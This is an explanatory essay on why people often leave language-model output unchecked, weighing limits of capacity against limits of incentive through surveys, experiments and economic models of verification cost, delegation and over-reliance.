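# Checking the Output of Language Models: Are People Unable to Do It or Unrewarded for It?

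## What checking involves and how the two limits differ

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write prose, code or analysis on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on them. Their output is fluent and often correct, but some of it cites sources that do not exist, contains bad reasoning, or answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for its purpose before relying on it. LLMs produce work faster than people can check it, and people use much of it without checking.

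One explanation for why people don't check a language model's output well is that they lack the time, skill, attention or information. Another is that they could check it but gain too little from doing so. A third view is that human checking need not be the limit at all. The difference matters in practice because a company that hires more reviewers when its existing ones have no reason to read carefully will spend its money badly.

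How much output goes unchecked is hard to measure. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The remaining 71% includes an unknown amount of checking done outside the chat, which transcripts do not show. Surveys give much higher figures, though people probably overstate how much they check. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used LLMs for a given assignment reported at least one method of checking. The most common was "manual reasoning", which could mean anything from deriving a result again to reading it over once. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said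 that they always check, 51% that they check selectively and 11% that they never do.

### What a person does when checking

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is correct and fit for use. In practice, evaluation involves several jobs, and a person can fail at any of them. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers evaluate LLM output. Each researcher thought aloud while spending half an hour on a real research task with an LLM they chose.

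The checker has to decide what to check. These researchers often chose claims that clashed with something they already knew. One noticed that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but left the mistake because it didn't affect their purpose. The same person insisted on tracing where a dataset came from, because the task depended on it. Relying on clashes works badly for newcomers, who know too little about a topic to notice them, and researchers new to a topic often did not check at all.

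The next step is to find evidence. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot answers in their sample invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, so the user usually has to find the source. One of the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed asked the LLM for sources three times and received invented references in correct academic format. Another searched a paper for the phrase "mind perception theory" and found nothing, because the LLM had reworded the passage, but found it after dropping the word "theory".

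A claim can pass all these checks and still be useless. A researcher who wanted papers on storytelling in health design got an answer that mentioned storytelling at the start but then listed papers about something else. Judging whether an output is fit for purpose means comparing it with the need behind the request, and an opening that paraphrases the request makes a mismatch harder to see.

If the checker finds an error, someone has to correct it and then check the correction. The checker also has to stop at some point. One researcher looked up a quotation, found it more or less accurate, and accepted the next two without checking them. Six others put off checking until they used the material in their own work, which, according to Visani Scozzi and colleagues, may never happen.

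### Why checking differs from creating

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay on the Kansas Press Association's website, that hard work remains once a draft exists. People who create something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough, but a checker has no natural stopping point, because errors could be of any kind and anywhere in the text, and there may be none. The checker also starts at a disadvantage to the author. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. She also cites research showing that readers find text more credible when it is easy to read, and LLMs write very readable text.

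Feigh divides the difficulty of checking into three burdens. The cognitive burden is the open-ended search just described. The time burden arises because each error found starts a new round of correction and rechecking, and people are less likely to fix a mistake when the fix takes more work. The motivational burden arises because writing produces visible progress, whereas an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong.

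Better models do not remove these burdens and may add to some of them. Feigh compares the checker to an airport security screener, who misses unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat is not there. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, concludes that highly accurate output can take more work to verify as its errors become rarer. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes users failing to notice errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

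An older problem about who is in charge underlies these burdens. In 1985 David Woods, an engineering psychologist then at Westinghouse, considered a hypothetical expert system, a program that gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both authority and responsibility. The expert system separates the two. The user remains responsible for the outcome and may in principle override the program, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind. He feared that users would come to reject everything or accept everything, and that they would be especially prone to accept everything where a mistaken override would have serious consequences for them.

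An LLM user can do more than accept or reject an output. They can ask again, demand sources or rewrite a paragraph. But each of these takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and a user short of both is left with accepting or rejecting it.

### Delegation, over-reliance and who bears the cost

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, distinguish three ways a worker can handle a task: doing it by hand; pure delegation, where the worker uses an AI's result unchecked; and verified delegation, where the worker checks the AI's result and redoes the task on finding an error. With one set of illustrative values in their model, the AI gets the task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so pure delegation does worse than working by hand. With verified delegation, if the worker catches half of the AI's errors, the success rate rises to about 78% (0.65 + 0.35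 × 0.5 × 0.75). This slightly overstates the benefit of checking, because the model assumes that workers never mistake a right answer for a wrong one.

In the model, workers might choose the 65% because they weigh their own gains, losses and effort, which need not match the employer's. Delegation can therefore benefit the worker and harm the institution even when the worker is not lazy and has not misjudged anything. Economists call this harm an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it. For example, an analyst saves an hour by forwarding a report unchecked, and the manager who acts on a wrong figure in it bears the consequences. Workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work, is a common case. Futurism's *Worker Bee* cites a survey that measures the hours recipients lose to it.

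Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer where one's own judgement would have done better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building and supervising AI programmers, uses the term more broadly, for accepting any incorrect AI output. Over-reliance often occurs together with pure delegation, but the two are different. Somebody who accepts a correct answer without reading it has delegated without checking, but has not over-relied on the AI in that instance.

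Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) give a clear example in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* They showed Greek teachers a piece of student work with each of its five answers already marked right or wrong, together with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, others that an algorithm had. Both groups corrected only part of the error, and the remaining gap between their grades and the fair grade was 22% larger in the algorithm group. The 22% is based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points; the raw averages, 1.39 and 1.59, differ by 0.20. When the suggested grade was too generous, the algorithm label made no detectable difference.

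Working out the fair grade took only quick arithmetic, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result. The stakes were the same across the groups, but the teachers' beliefs about who had proposed the grade differed. Those who rated the algorithm's ability highly were more willing to leave its harsh grade unchanged. A mistaken belief in the algorithm's ability makes checking seem less worthwhile than it is. Accurate information about the AI's error rate might help more in this case than a bonus.

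### Two limits, one visible result

Under a capacity limit, checking fails because people lack the time, skill, attention or information to do it, however much they are paid. Under an incentive limit, someone could check the output but would have to do the work and receive too little of the benefit.

Being unable to check a document and being unrewarded for checking it look alike from outside, because both leave the document unchecked. A similar ambiguity arises in software teams. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for others to review before it joins the main program. Sometimes a reviewer approves it without comment, and may have read it carefully, hurriedly or not at all.

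Woods came close to this distinction in a footnote. He proposed describing a person who filters a machine's output by two quantities: how well the person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and how much evidence the person requires before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the harms and benefits of each outcome. The first resembles capacity and the second responds to incentives, but the match is imperfect. A reviewer who barely glances at a document will also be poor at telling correct work from incorrect work, so a low detection rate alone is not enough to determine whether the reviewer lacked ability or did not try.

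The two limits differ in which changes improve checking. If people check better when they get more time, better tools or more skill, and their rewards stay the same, they lacked capacity. They lacked incentive if they check better once they have a reason to, without any change in time, tools or skill.

Take a reviewer who has six hours a day and needs 20 minutes to check an item properly. Six hours is 360 minutes, enough for 18 items. If 36 arrive, the reviewer can give each of them 10 minutes, half of what it needs, or check 18 and leave the other 18 unread. Gan offers a formula for such cases:

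share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1

Here V is the reviewer's available time, κ the time one item takes, G the number of items and m the share of checking that a mechanical test can do. With no mechanical help, the reviewer can check 360 / (20 × 36), or one half, of the items. If software could handle a fifth of the checking, the share checked would rise to 0.6. The formula has no term for a bonus. A bonus might persuade this reviewer to choose the 18 items more carefully, but reading all 36 would still take 12 hours, and the reviewer has only six.

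A second reviewer with the same hours and skill receives only 12 items, which would take four hours to check. This reviewer skims each one in five minutes and spends the other five hours writing, because the employer counts finished drafts and nobody counts errors caught. By Gan's formula, the share the reviewer could check is 1, the maximum. That is correct as a measure of capacity but poorly predicts how much the reviewer will check, which is consistent with Gan's warning that the formula describes a constraint and leaves out how people allocate their attention. Given extra hours, the reviewer would write more drafts. Credit for each error caught, or blame for each one missed, would probably change how the reviewer spends the day.

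### How far to trust the test

Experimental economics gives the test some support. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for good performance. Pay tended to help where it increased effort and effort improved the result. It often made no difference where the task was too hard or people were already trying. In one of the studies, by Libby and Lipe, participants read a list of 28 controls that an accountant might look for in an audit, then had to recall them and recognise them on a new list. Those whose pay depended on their score put more effort into both tasks, working about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. They recalled more of the controls (12.0 against 9.8) but were barely better at recognising them (16.3 against 15.8).

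A bonus that fails to improve checking does not by itself prove a capacity limit, since the reviewer may have been doing their best from the start. Pay can even reduce accuracy. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a formula that predicted students' honours correctly 70% of the time. Those who earned money for accuracy tended to abandon the formula and scored 63%, compared with 66% for unpaid participants. A reviewer offered a bonus for catching errors might likewise start overruling correct output.

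An improvement after a reward is offered can also mislead. School psychologists use a similar test to separate pupils who "can't do" arithmetic from those who "won't do" it. They offer a prize and set the same worksheet again. Denison (2013), in *Utility of an Error Analysis and Performance Deficit Assessment*, tested four eight- or nine-year-olds this way. All four raised their scores by more than 30%, which suggested that the problem was motivation. Over the following sessions, Denison worked through 12 separate skills with them. The reward alone was enough for one skill, five needed instruction as well as the reward, and six improved with neither, perhaps through practice. Four children are a very small sample, but the same caution applies at work. If employees check carefully for one afternoon after a manager announces a prize, that is weak evidence of how they will check over the following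 month.

Tools also make it harder to tell the two limits apart, because a tool that speeds up checking also reduces the effort involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes experiments in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort, and also when the consequences of an error became more salient. If software cut the checking time from 20 minutes to five, the overloaded reviewer would get through all 36 items in three hours, and the skimming reviewer might start checking too, since a full check would take no longer than a skim. An improvement after a new tool therefore fits either diagnosis. Giving reviewers extra hours or a reward, one at a time, separates the two more cleanly.

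The answer also depends on whose choice we consider. The reviewer cannot change the six-hour limit, but the employer chose it, and an employer who bore the full cost of missed errors might pay for a second reviewer. Fixing one limit also doesn't prevent the other. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate, and adds that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity. If the employer pays the skimming reviewer to read properly but then sends 36 items a day instead of 12, half of them will still go unread.

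## The view that people cannot check fast enough

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a detailed economic case for a capacity limit in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Their argument depends only on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little instruction. They argue that as agents make work cheap to produce, growth comes to depend on how much of that work people can check and take responsibility for. A manager who can judge one agent's work may still be unable to judge the work of a hundred, because the manager's hours don't increase with the number of agents.

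The same idea may explain which AI products caught on first. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code all produce output a user can judge in seconds. Work on longer and riskier jobs can't be judged that quickly, and the model covers what happens as agents take on those jobs.

### Two costs and the gap between them

Catalini and colleagues line up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest and number them from 0 to 1. Each task i has two costs. The cost to automate it is

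c_A(i) = i / K

where K is the scale of automation, meaning computing power combined with the knowledge AI systems can draw on. If K doubles, the cost of automating every task halves. The cost to verify the same task is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is the wage of the person checking, S is people's stock of experience, and t(i) is the feedback latency, the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. Programmers learn of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often foresee how work will turn out. The argument depends on a difference between the two costs: cheaper computing lowers the cost to automate, but the price of computing is not part of the cost to verify.

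A firm has reason to automate a task when c_A(i) is below w, the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the task when c_H(i) is below B, the verification budget, which is the most it will pay for the check. These thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Cheaper to automate than to pay a person? | Check within budget? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code with quick, reliable tests |
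| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Auditing every line of a huge AI-written program |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Steering a long peace negotiation |

Three shares summarise the whole economy. The share of tasks worth automating is m_A, which works out as w × K up to a maximum of 1. The share that people can afford to check is m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, covers the tasks that pass both tests, so it is the size of the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the difference between the first two:

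Δm = m_A − m_H

Suppose the wage and the stock of experience both equal 1, the budget is 0.5, and each task's feedback latency equals its number, so tasks that are harder to automate also take longer to judge. People can then afford to check the easier half of all tasks. If K is 0.4, agents are worth using for 40% of tasks, and people can check all of them. If K doubles to 0.8, agents take on 80% of tasks, but people can still check only 50%. The gap is then 0.3, which means 30% of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone. When K reaches 1, agents are worth using for every task, and half of the tasks are too expensive to check.

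The gap can mislead because it is a net figure. An economy may have a gap of zero and still have a good deal of unchecked AI work if it also has many artisan tasks, which people can check but machines can't do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues therefore identify the size of the runaway risk zone, m_A − s_v, as the source of danger.

Unchecked work does no harm if it happens to be right, so the model also tracks alignment, τ, a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. It changes over time as follows:

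change in τ = (1 − τ) × T_nm − τ × η × Δm₊

T_nm is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking agents, η is how readily agents drift from people's intentions, and Δm₊ is the measurability gap when it is positive and zero otherwise. With the gap at 0.3 and η at 1, alignment settles at 0.25 if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, and at about 0.63 if they spend half. The resulting waste is

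X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L

where L is the amount of agent labour in use and s_v now means the checkable share of that labour alone. In the example agents do 80% of tasks and people can check 50%, so three-eighths of the agents' work is uncheckable. With alignment at 0.63, about 14% of agent labour uses up resources without serving anyone's purpose, and with alignment at 0.25 the figure is 28%. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like good output until the feedback arrives.

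### Why capacity may shrink

So far experience has stayed fixed while automation grew. Catalini and colleagues expect it to fall. In their model people divide their time between routine work (T_m), oversight (T_nm) and deliberate practice (T_sim), and the three shares cannot add up to more than 1. Experience grows through routine work and practice, and fades at a rate d:

change in S = T_m + T_sim − d × S

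Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d. If automation halves people's routine work and nobody practises instead, experience eventually halves and the cost of every check doubles. In the worked example, the share of tasks people could afford to check would drop from a half to a quarter. The paper calls this the missing junior loop. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini told Murray that "the ladder is breaking." Beginners learn by doing ordinary work next to experts and seeing which details the experts attend to and which they ignore. A firm that gives the ordinary work to agents saves money now but trains fewer people who could check those agents later.

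The main evidence is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Catalini and colleagues cite. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced tasks, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where AI assisted people's judgement. This fits the first step of the argument, that firms hire fewer beginners, but the study didn't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking.

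In the model, experience moves gradually towards its new level. If 5% of it faded each year, half of the eventual loss would take about 14 years to appear. A shortage of juniors today therefore threatens checking in the 2030s and 2040s, but it is a poor explanation of why so much output goes unchecked now.

The experience equation also leaves out oversight time, so it implies that a junior who spends all day checking AI drafts beside a senior colleague learns nothing from it. Feigh's point that people remember what they produce better than what they read gives this assumption some support, but it suggests only that the junior would learn less from checking drafts than from writing them. Catalini and colleagues suggest that simulated practice could replace the lost work, much as pilots train in flight simulators. In the equation, an hour of simulated practice adds as much experience as an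 hour of real work.

Experts face what the paper calls the codifier's curse. When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract or a programmer reviews its code, their work leaves a record that a later system can learn from. This adds their knowledge to K and lowers the cost of automating similar work. An expert could refuse the job, but another would take the fee, so experts as a group train their replacements even if they would all prefer not to.

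This mechanism widens the gap by raising what agents can do. It is less clear whether it also lowers what people can check. The records that experts leave behind include logs of rare failures and audit trails, which Catalini and colleagues recommend collecting because they make later checks faster. The core equations leave the curse out, so we cannot tell from the model which effect is larger.

### What scientists report

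If checking is the scarce step, the shortage should be visible in science, where a prediction has to be tested before it becomes a finding. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

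Checking also uses up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output. 46% spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

Checks differ greatly between fields. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and try it in a living system. Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, after interviewing Codreanu, that checking a model's output in physical fields means doing the experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate little beyond some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Higher pay for biologists would not remove this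 capacity limit, because a study of aging in mice still has to wait for the mice to age.

Checking also depends partly on money. Zou added that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experimental validation as costly and slow, and lists scientists' reluctance to invest in testing AI's suggestions as another obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with its researchers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, who can pay for more testing.

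The survey is limited evidence of a shortage. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and relied on self-reports. They did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering. A backlog will also grow whenever idea generation speeds up more than testing does, even if scientists are testing more ideas than before.

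Some evidence suggests that scientists are selective about which AI output they attend to. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. A follow-up may be a request for clarification or revision as well as a check, so this figure does not measure how often the scientists checked the output. Still, the pattern resembles what Catalini and colleagues expect as output grows, which is that people will stop inspecting everything and choose what to look at.

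In a backlog, unlike in the runaway risk zone, the hypotheses are waiting to be checked and nobody is relying on them yet. In software, Murray writes, people cannot audit everything that AI produces and often "the code ships anyway". A software firm can sell a program that nobody has fully read, whereas a biologist gains little by announcing an untested protein function. Because the rewards for going ahead differ, slow checking delays the work in biology but lets errors through in software.

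### How much of the scarcity is a price

The model treats that reward as part of the cost comparison. Rearranging the condition for an affordable check gives

t(i) < B × S / w

The budget and the stock of experience appear in the formula only as a product. In the worked example, doubling either one would bring every task within reach. The formula therefore does not distinguish an economy in which nobody knows enough to check from one in which nobody will pay for checking. A shortage that disappears when someone raises the budget, with skills and tools unchanged, is an incentive limit under the test that separates the two limits.

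A price can reflect a real scarcity, though. One firm that doubles its budget can hire experts away from its rivals. If every firm does the same, the number of experts barely changes for years and wages may double too, which leaves B / w and the checkable share unchanged. This is a good defence of the capacity view, but the core model does not capture it, because it takes wages and budgets as given and ignores how they affect each other. In the longer run, firms or governments could train more experts, which again raises the question of who pays.

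The condition also leaves out how many hours people have for checking and how much output they have to check. In the model, oversight time affects alignment but not the verifiable share. Gan's formula describes a shortage of time directly, using a reviewer who has six hours and 36 items. Catalini and colleagues make the same argument in words. They say that experts are few, output grows with capital, and even firms that hire experts will have to check samples. Their equations show only that checking can cost more than a firm is willing to pay.

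The formula for the cost to verify multiplies the expert's wage by the whole wait for feedback, although the expert might need only an afternoon to read the document. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains answerable for the outcome until the truth emerges, which may take years. The cost therefore includes both the labour of inspection and something like an insurance premium for bearing responsibility, and faster reading would reduce only the labour.

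In an extension of the model, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so someone with twice the experience might earn four times as much. That expert would finish a check in half the time and charge twice as much for it. Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why the best checkers may be too expensive in difficult fields. But if the same formula is applied to the whole economy, checking becomes cheaper as experience declines, which contradicts the missing junior loop. Both claims can be true if one is about an individual's experience and the other is about the total supply of experts, but the paper uses the same symbol for both.

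Some of the scarcity of verification follows from how Catalini and colleagues define it. They count any check that software can perform, such as an automatic test of a program, as production, and reserve "verification" for what nobody can yet measure. They also distrust using AI to check AI because the two may share blind spots, so only the hard checks are left for people.

How much work a check takes also depends on choices made before it begins. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) observes that a scientific author has to set out an argument clearly only once, while every later reader who wants to verify an unclear one has to reconstruct it. If an extra hour of the author's time saved 20 readers ten minutes each, they would save 200 minutes in total, but the author would get none of that time back. *Redrawing the AI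 Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms buy and combine AI services, similarly argues that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in ways to evaluate the output, better evaluation technology should make it easier.

*Redrawing the AI Map* also predicts that customers will respond differently from the firms in Catalini and colleagues' model. It proposes that making AI services cheaper to assemble will spread their use less where verification is expensive, because buyers cannot confirm that the work meets their standards. In the model, firms keep using agents for whatever is cheap to automate, and unchecked work accumulates. If buyers held back instead, the shortage of checking would lead more to slower adoption and less to hidden errors.

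*Some Simple Economics of AGI* does not measure any of these quantities. Catalini and colleagues prove what follows from their assumptions and draw the curves with illustrative numbers. The evidence they cite is strongest on the cost to automate. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, AI accuracy rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. On checking, they cite Google's DORA reports, which link greater use of AI to less stable software delivery. That result could come from too few checkers or from checkers with no reason to look. They give no data on how the cost of a check, or the share of work that people can check, has changed over time. Their model predicts a widening gap, which is plausible for tasks with slow feedback.

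Catalini and colleagues also say outright that using unchecked output can be privately rational. In their account of the firm's decision, the firm chooses its budget B to keep the following sum as low as possible:

spending on checks + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L

The new symbol, ℓ, is the firm's own loss per unit of harm from unchecked work, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. When ℓ is close to zero, the firm gains almost nothing from checking, so its best checking budget falls to the minimum. The budget rises with ℓ. It also rises with L, because a firm that uses more agents has more to lose, which counts against the idea that volume alone must crowd out checking. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm responsible.

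They therefore distinguish two blind spots. The structural one is a capacity limit that no budget could overcome, because feedback takes too long or the system is too complex for anyone to follow. In the economic one, a check is possible but costs more than the firm will pay. Sometimes the firm is right to skip it, as with a typing error in an internal memo. But if the harm would fall mostly on customers or the public, the firm may skip a check that is worth its full cost, even when it could hire competent reviewers.

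## The view that people have too little reason to check

An employee can have too little reason to check, like a firm that bears little of the harm from its errors. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li, economists at the University of Hong Kong, argue this in an essay for the university's Centre for AI, Management and Organization. They see unchecked work as a rational response to how employers reward people rather than a failure of work ethic.

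A long, polished and coherent report used to take effort to write, so managers could treat polish as a useful but imperfect sign of effort. An LLM can now produce such a report in minutes, and only a careful reader will discover whether its claims are true. Employers still reward what they can see, such as documents, slides and analyses. An employee who spends an afternoon confirming that a report is right hands in the same report as one who doesn't. If both get the same credit, employees have more to gain from spending that time on another report.

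### Whether polish still shows effort

The best evidence for the first part of this argument comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job and how long the worker spent on the proposal. Before LLMs became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In April 2023 the site introduced an AI tool that writes proposals. Among proposals written with it, the better tailored ones tended to have taken less effort. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted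 whether the worker an employer hired would complete the job.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool and found that the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, so people who still did the work themselves got less credit for it. Most workers sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, about two-thirds of the average for AI-assisted applications, which was about 0.44%. Even if editing caused the whole difference, the extra time would bring roughly one more offer for every 345 applications.

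Fahn and Li's claim that AI has broken the link between polish and effort is too strong as a general rule. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged their expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average. But it made evaluators more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, because it helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. Managers who have worked with people for years also have other evidence about them, which employers on Freelancer.com lack.

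A study of a large medical-device company supports the second part of the argument, that effort follows whatever an employer counts. The company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that query counts bunched at 200 and that 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. The study shows that many employees spent time on useless queries because their employer counted queries, but it doesn't show that people skip checks, since the company was measuring use of AI rather than finished documents.

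### When accepting a worse answer is rational

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the individual's choice as a formula. A person sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or works out their own. A right answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one brings a penalty β. The formula subtracts λ for the time and concentration it takes to work out an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

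| Choice | Final answer is right | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Work it out | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right without it. The average payoffs are then

accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

working it out: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

The person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

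P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The person's stakes are γ + β, the difference in value between being right and being wrong. Suppose the reward is 6, the penalty is 4 and the effort of working out the answer subtracts 1, a tenth of the stakes. Someone who is right 80% of the time will accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. At exactly 70%, the two choices have the same expected value: accepting yields 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3, and working it out yields 0.8 × 10 − 4 − 1 = 3. At 71%, accepting has the higher expected value, although the person would be right more often without the AI.

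This result doesn't depend on bias or ignorance, because the person wants to be right and, unlike the Greek teachers who overrated an algorithm's ability, knows both success rates.

Paying employees for each document, right or wrong, makes deferring more attractive. The fee for the current document adds the same amount to both payoffs, so it cancels out. But time spent thinking about that document delays the next fee, which raises λ. With the same stakes, raising the effort cost from 1 to 3 would lower the threshold from 70% to 50%.

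Holstein and colleagues call the gap between P_AI and P_H a misalignment that disappears only when effort is no burden. "Misalignment" is too strong a word when the person bears all the consequences. In the example, working out the answer improves accuracy by ten percentage points, a gain worth 1, but the burden of the effort is also 1. Accepting the AI's answer therefore loses the person nothing overall, though it is over-reliance as researchers usually define it. Their remedy, a bonus for correct independent work, reduced reliance on the AI in their experiment. Whether the bonus is worth paying depends on who else the errors affect.

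### When the error falls on someone else

In most jobs, the person who accepts the answer bears only part of the consequences. Suppose the stakes are still 10, but a colleague, a client or the public bears most of them. The worker's effort to check is still 1, but the rule now applies only to the worker's own share of the stakes.

| Share of the stakes the worker bears | Least accurate AI the worker will accept |
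|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| Half | 60% |
| A quarter | 40% |
| A fifth | 30% |
| An eighth | 0% |

Suppose a worker bears a fifth of the stakes and has an AI that is right half the time. Working out the answer would raise the chance of being right by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 in total. The worker's share of that is only 0.6, which is less than the effort of 1, so the worker accepts the AI's answer. This leaves the worker 0.4 better off and other people 2.4 worse off than if the worker had worked out the answer.

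The worker's share also depends on whether anyone finds the error. If one error in ten is penalized, a worker deciding whether to check faces an expected penalty of a tenth of the full amount. Fahn and Li describe how Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund the government part of its fee for a 237-page report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that do not exist. Deloitte paid only because someone had read the report closely enough to find the errors.

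Colleagues can also penalise people who send them bad work by trusting them less, which gives senders some reason to check. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those whose answers they analysed, 63.6% expected the sender to read and verify the work first, and 18.9% objected to senders who leave the checking to the recipient. One complained that sending a polished but unverified draft "moves the work of catching errors onto me". Some respondents said they trust such senders less afterwards.

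Recipients' judgment gives senders less reason to check than it seems to, because recipients often judge by stock phrases and formatting, which a sender can remove without checking any claims. Recipients may also misjudge the sender. *AI Workslop* (2026), a paper on workplace ethics, argues that output of this kind is not good evidence that the sender withheld effort, because the sender may have tried but lacked the skill.

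In research, poor incentives for authors can leave readers unable to check everything. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an author who gains something from each paper and bears only the effort of writing it. A reader can ignore the paper, trust it or verify it. Verifying is better than trusting when the effort of checking is less than the chance that the paper is wrong multiplied by the damage a wrong paper would do. Readers bear that damage, so they have a good reason to check. But the attention available in a field is limited, and an author loses nothing when a paper uses it up. As writing takes less effort, authors have reason to produce more papers than their readers can verify.

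Firms face a similar problem with each other. Catalini and colleagues point out that when one firm checks output, it also helps the rest of the economy by creating precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. The firm pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of this benefit.

### Tasks that are hard to edit or to verify

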